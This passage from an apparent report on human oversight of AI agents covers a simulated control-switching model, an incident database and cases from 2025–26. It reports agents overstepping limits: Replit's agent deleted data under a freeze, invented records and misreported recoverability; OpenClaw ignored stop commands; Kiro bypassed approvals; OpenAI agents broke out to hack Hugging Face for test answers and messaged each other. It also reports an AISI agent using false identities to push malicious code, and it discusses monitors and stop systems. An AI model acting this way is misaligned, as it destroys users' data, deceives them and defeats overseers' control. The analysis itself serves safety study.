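*H* is the increase due to past errors, and *e* is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. In the simulations, the base rate *μ* is 0.6 errors per unit of time, counting both kinds. If *H* is 1, the error rate is about 1.6 when the agent works alone, 1.1 with half effort, and 0.6 with full effort, because checking does not reduce the base rate.

The cost of checking grows with the square of the effort, from 0.31 per unit of time at half effort to 1.25 at full effort. Checking at half effort therefore removes half of the additional errors at a quarter of the cost of full effort.

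The model weighs the project's value, both along the way and at the end, against four kinds of cost:

- Running the project costs at least 3.25 per unit of time with a person in charge, and at least 1.5 with the agent alone.
- Swings in the project's value carry a penalty, because the owner dislikes risk.
- Each change of control costs 0.20.
- A high switching rate has a cost of its own, which grows with the square of the rate.

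Yan and colleagues chose these values for the simulation and did not measure them in a real project.

### Taking over at a rate

The Electric Elves' agents planned definite times at which to take a decision back. Here the controller sets only a switching rate, and chance determines the exact moment. At a constant rate *ν*, the mean wait is 1/*ν*, and the chance of a switch by time *t* is

1 − exp(−*νt*)

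At a rate of 0.2 switches a minute, the mean wait is 5 minutes, and the chance that control switches within 10 minutes is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86 per cent. The controller can change the rate at any time, for instance after a new error.

For a controller that knows everything about the simulated project, the best rate is

*ν* = (*G* − 0.20) / 0.30

*G* is how much more the project would be worth in the other mode, and the simulation keeps the rate between 0 and 4. If human control is worth 0.26 more than leaving the agent alone, the rate is 0.2. If it is worth 0.5 more, the rate is 1, and if it is worth at least 1.4 more, the rate is 4.

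The same rule applies to handing the work back. Whoever has the work keeps it while the values of the two modes are within 0.20 of each other, so control doesn't pass back and forth over small differences.

The rule cannot represent an emergency stop. Even at the maximum rate, there is a 1.8 per cent chance that control has not changed after one unit of time. A user who sees an agent about to delete a live database needs a control that always stops it at once. The model is better suited to slower decisions about how much supervision a project needs.

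### Results in simulated projects

Yan and colleagues tested this way of sharing control only in simulation, with no real agent or supervisor. They trained a program by trial and error to set the controls based on a record of past errors in which older errors count less. They ran it on 4,096 simulated projects starting in each mode. The scores combine benefits and costs, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

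| Who has control | Score, starting with AI | Score, starting with a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | −98.1 | n/a |
| Person throughout | n/a | −96.0 |
| Switching, learned with error history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switching, learned without error history | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Switching, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

When the program that learned when to switch control had the error history, it did better than both kinds of fixed control and came close to the benchmark with full information. When it lacked that history and a person started in control, it did worse than leaving the person in charge throughout.

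This advantage is less surprising because the researchers made the simulated errors follow a Hawkes process, so the record of past errors was bound to contain useful information. Even then, that record did not help two of the three other learning methods they tried. The published intervals also leave out how much the results would vary if they retrained the program.

In one simulated project that lasted 8 units of time, the person took over from the agent at 1.46, handed the work back at 3.88, took over again at 4.94 and handed it back at 7.25. No errors occurred while she was in charge. As the effect of the earlier errors faded, she checked less and became more likely to hand the work back.

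The researchers then varied how strongly errors clustered and the cost of human control, training a new program for each setting. These results are for projects that started with the AI in control. A burst is at least three errors within one unit of time.

| Setting | Time with a person in charge | Errors per project | Projects with a burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 5.4 | 46% |
| Clustering at half the baseline | 0.9% | 5.6 | 46% |
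| Clustering at 1.5 times the baseline | 73.6% | 5.1 | 39% |
| Human cost 25% lower | 76.0% | 5.1 | 37% |
| Human cost 25% higher | 13.7% | 6.2 | 57% |

Projects had fewer errors when clustering was stronger, because a person spent much more time in charge. A manager who judged danger by the number of errors could mistake the most dangerous setting for the safest and remove the supervision that was keeping errors down.

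The cost of human control had an equally large effect. When the fixed part of that cost rose by two thirds, from its lowest setting to its highest, the share of time with a person in charge fell from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. The person checked harder while in charge, but total checking still fell by about three quarters. A firm that misjudged the cost of its supervisors' time by 25 per cent could therefore have far too much supervision or far too little.

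Work tended to stay with whoever started it when the fee for each switch was higher. When the fee quadrupled, the share of time under human control rose from 58 to 82 per cent in projects that a person started, but fell from 45 to 43 per cent in projects that the AI started.

### Errors that nobody notices

The simulated controller detects every error as soon as it happens. In the Azure session, the failed read was immediately obvious, but someone had to compare the false report about npm with the source code to catch it. Errors that nobody notices don't enter the controller's record, so it may hand work back while the real risk is still high.

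Some errors go unnoticed for much longer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how an agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds apps, wrote an access check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

The model also assumes that, apart from the fixed fee for taking over, a person can direct the work well immediately. Someone who had not been following the work would first have to find out what the agent had done.

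A recent error is not always a good reason to take over, either. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through typed commands, found that 71 per cent of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. While recovery was still possible, 92 per cent of successful runs responded to at least one sign of an error, compared with 37 per cent of failed runs. The agent's response to a failed read may therefore be more informative than the failure itself, though the Hawkes model counts only the failure. Users often rely on a different sign and step in when progress stalls. Only 18 per cent of the failed runs ended soon after success had become impossible, so a supervisor cannot assume that an agent that keeps working is still making progress.

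## AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 in which people stepped in late

Real agents have sometimes kept working after users told them to stop, whereas in the switching model an agent stops working alone as soon as a person takes over. In other cases, users discovered a mistake only after the agent had finished making it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the Carnegie Mellon University study that describes Lovable's faulty access check, covers 695 incidents, including many of these two kinds.

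Wang, Xiao and colleagues started from two public databases that summarize news reports of harm or controversy involving AI. The databases held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched them for 98 named agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then read the source reports for 950 candidates and dropped 255 because the system was not an agent, it had done no actual harm, or the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. In a sample of 280 records that the search did not select, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total.

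Two of the researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. They also rated the agent's autonomy as low if the user took part in each step, and high if the agent took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or watched. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot.

Two of the 12 kinds concern late intervention.

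| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention: people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff: someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and did not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |

In the 54 high-autonomy cases, users typically got control back late or not at all. One agent running in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The control-room operator in the first section's example needed 30 seconds to understand a fault, decide and act, so even someone watching the screen would probably have been too slow to stop the agent.

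The 25 low-autonomy cases of failed intervention were mostly conversations in which the system continued after the user objected. For example, users of the companion chatbot Replika rejected its sexual advances, but it kept making them. At high autonomy, the agent's actions could accumulate while people tried to stop it. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending out technicians by mistake despite staff efforts to stop it, and stopping it would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

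### Why the counts are not failure rates

To calculate how often interventions fail, we would need to know how often people try them, but stops that work seldom make the news. Suppose one stop button fails in 1 per cent of 5,000 uses and another fails in half of 100 uses. Each fails 50 times, so a database of failures would make them look equally reliable.

The databases also over-represent severe harm, consumer products and events that English-language journalists cover, and they rarely include failures that a company caught internally. High-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so comparing them with low-autonomy ones partly compares newer systems with older ones. The split of 54 to 6 is also close to what the definitions imply, since a user who is absent between steps can hardly intervene in time. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common each failure is, and their collection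 is better evidence of how interventions fail than of how often.

### Replit: a freeze that the agent ignored

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was using Replit's coding agent to build an application on a database of business contacts. He had written his main rules in capital letters, and the agent worked well enough for eight days, although he was beginning to lose trust in it. On the ninth day it deleted the records of 1,206 executives. It also invented 4,000 user records and wrongly told him that the lost data could not be recovered. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the story from a Fortune report.

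Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but this was only a typed instruction, and the agent could still change the live database. It deleted the records without asking, so he had no approval prompt to reject. A person could therefore have prevented the deletion only before the agent ran the command, by cutting off its access to the live data or giving it a copy to work on. Lemkin's fading trust gave him a reason to do this by the eighth day, if Replit's settings allowed it. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was separating development databases from live ones, so its own designers may have been best placed to prevent the loss.

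Lemkin could also limit the damage later by restoring the data, as long as a usable copy existed. If he had believed the agent and given up, the loss could have become permanent. A user in this position needs to check what can be recovered independently of the agent.

### OpenClaw: a stop command that had no effect

In early 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), gave an OpenClaw agent access to her e-mail. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

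Yue noticed and used her phone to order the agent repeatedly to stop, but it kept deleting e-mails. She had to get to her computer to shut down the program, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 of them.

She had noticed the fault, understood it, decided what to do and acted, but her action had no effect. She could have saved every message only before the first deletion, by letting the agent read e-mail but not delete it. Once deletion began, a working stop command would still have saved most of them. If the agent was deleting 40 messages a minute (an invented figure) and she took five minutes to reach her computer, a phone command that worked after 30 seconds would have limited the loss to 20 messages instead of 200.

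Huang argues that users should approve outcomes rather than individual operations. A user might agree to 47 commands in a row without seeing their combined effect. Some coding tools therefore ask users to approve a description of the finished result before the agent starts. This would help with commands that are harmful only in combination. But Yue had clearly stated the outcome she wanted, and the agent lost it, so a description protects the user only if something other than the agent's memory enforces it.

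Even a separate control can fail if the agent inherits the right to bypass it. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live cloud systems. In December 2025 its Kiro agent, using an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug, bypassed this rule and deleted and recreated an environment. A cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements only after the outage.

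### Days to detect, about an hour to stop

In July 2026, two organizations testing AI agents' hacking skills found that the agents had acted against real people and companies. At OpenAI, agents reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had given its agents internet access. In 10 of its 122 test runs, an agent went beyond the task.

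The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August.

| Incident | Start | Detection | Stop | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, as OpenAI saw them | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| The same agents, as Hugging Face saw them | 11 July | Week of 13 July | Same week | 16 July |
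| AISI's test runs | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | 4 August |

Detecting the activity took much longer than stopping it. AISI's agents were active for roughly 72 hours before the alert and at most an hour after it. Halving the detection time would have saved about a day and a half, compared with at most half an hour from stopping the runs twice as fast.

AISI found the activity through its general security monitoring because it had no live monitoring of the runs. It is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. After intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

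In the most serious case in AISI's test, an agent used false identities to press an outsider, the maintainer of a public software project, to accept malicious code. He refused before AISI knew about the attempt. He was judging an unusual request about his own project, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, who let through most of the dangerous commands. AISI found no harm to anyone, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

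### The alerts OpenAI had already received

Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, but staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
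- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made an internal server unavailable, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on it. They took the server offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents reached the internet the next day.

OpenAI intervened before the break-in but handed control back too soon. It had fixed the faults it knew about, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered, although some of their colleagues had seen the messages in May and June.

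The decision of 27 June was easier to defend at the time than it is now, because the agents were supposed to be hacking and an alert about apparent hacking could seem normal. If staff had stopped the test then and not restarted it until they understood the agents' behaviour, they would have had two weeks before the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

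The 20 July stop also took time to complete. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version running and shut that down too. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military systems, argues that response time should be counted until someone confirms that the stop worked. By that measure, OpenAI's response took much longer than the one day between alert and stop shown in the table.

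In November OpenAI described Control Room, a system for stopping models across its research computers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a model stops at most 35 seconds after someone decides to stop it. The program that runs each model must request permission before producing an answer, and Control Room blocks the request if staff have stopped the task. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it is working again. OpenAI already uses Control Room for research on its most advanced models and was extending it to the rest.

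The 35 seconds start from the decision to stop. An agent that can delete a database in nine seconds could finish well before the stop took effect. A fast stop also would not have helped on 27 June, when staff decided to let the test continue. A second model that monitors the agents in training may help more, because it can trigger the stop itself. OpenAI says that in September this monitor caught a model that had contacted an outside chatbot during training.

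### What the pauses cost

After the break-in, OpenAI (2026) accepted tighter controls "at the cost of research velocity". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August the company said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI also paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet. Some of this work had resumed under tighter controls by mid-August, according to TechSpot. But OpenAI said much of the work involving Astra, its next model, would stay paused until staff had moved it to a more secure setup. OpenAI was giving priority to safety research, which suggests the pause had delayed some of that too.

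The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. If a job needs 100 hours of computing and the monitor adds 20, monitoring takes one sixth of the total. If OpenAI monitored only half its work, the share would be one eleventh. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the burden when it calls it a severe tax on research and likens it to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster.

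A second pause followed in September. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond what users asked (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The agents appeared to have gathered only public information, though in one case they posted it elsewhere. Training resumed about a week later, on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

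OpenAI's *Research acceleration* says that the weeks of work the company recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September, and grew faster after the July incident. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who left other projects. The company does not separate the two, so the figure does not show how much staff time other research lost.

These figures cover delay, computing and labour. They do not show what the pauses prevented, which nobody can observe directly.

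### Stopping on early signs

OpenAI's investigation found that some models had received rewards during training after using forbidden methods, which makes a model more likely to use them again. If training continues while staff decide whether a warning is serious, it may therefore strengthen the behaviour that prompted the warning. This is a reason to stop early, and it is easy to overlook because the damage does not appear until later.

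*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* argues that an organization should have to show that an agent's permissions are still justified, and reduce them in proportion to its doubts. Otherwise, it may keep the agent running because it cannot prove that anything dangerous is happening. The article also mentions that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its Claude models, several of them during ordinary use, so the problem is not confined to hacking tests.

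The main objection to stepping in early is that most early signs turn out to be false alarms. If one alert in 500 were real and every alert halted training for two weeks, the company would lose 19 years of training time for each real problem it caught. Tests are meant to find out what an agent will do, and stopping one at the first odd action can leave people knowing less. President Trump objects to slowing down at all. He told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

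False alarms are a stronger objection when each stop is more disruptive. OpenAI describes a monitor for long tasks that pauses a session when the model seems to be getting round a limit, and lets the user continue if nothing is wrong. If each alert took two minutes to clear and only one in 500 was a real problem, finding it would take about 17 hours of checking. That would be worthwhile for an agent with access to a company's live data. Weak signs can justify pausing briefly or cutting off internet access, but halting all training needs stronger evidence.

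On 27 June OpenAI could have disconnected the agents from the shared server and let them keep working separately. The test would have produced less information, but staff could have diagnosed the problem without rushing, unlike Knight Capital's technicians, whose program kept trading while they looked for the fault.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes the ability to stop a legal requirement for some systems. Article 14 says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that help decide whom to hire or who gets credit. The overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

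- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "in a safe state" matter because switching a system off can do harm, as it would in a moving car. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Article generally also requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

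These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028.

Article 14 sets no response time. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. This flexibility is sensible because systems differ so much in how long they can wait for a person to step in. But providers must work out how fast a stop must be, and a provider could install a button that works too slowly to prevent the harm. Huang makes a related criticism that the Article does not specify whether people must oversee single operations or their combined outcome.

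The Article would probably not have covered most of the incidents described here, even if it had been in force. A general coding or e-mail agent is not usually classed as high-risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
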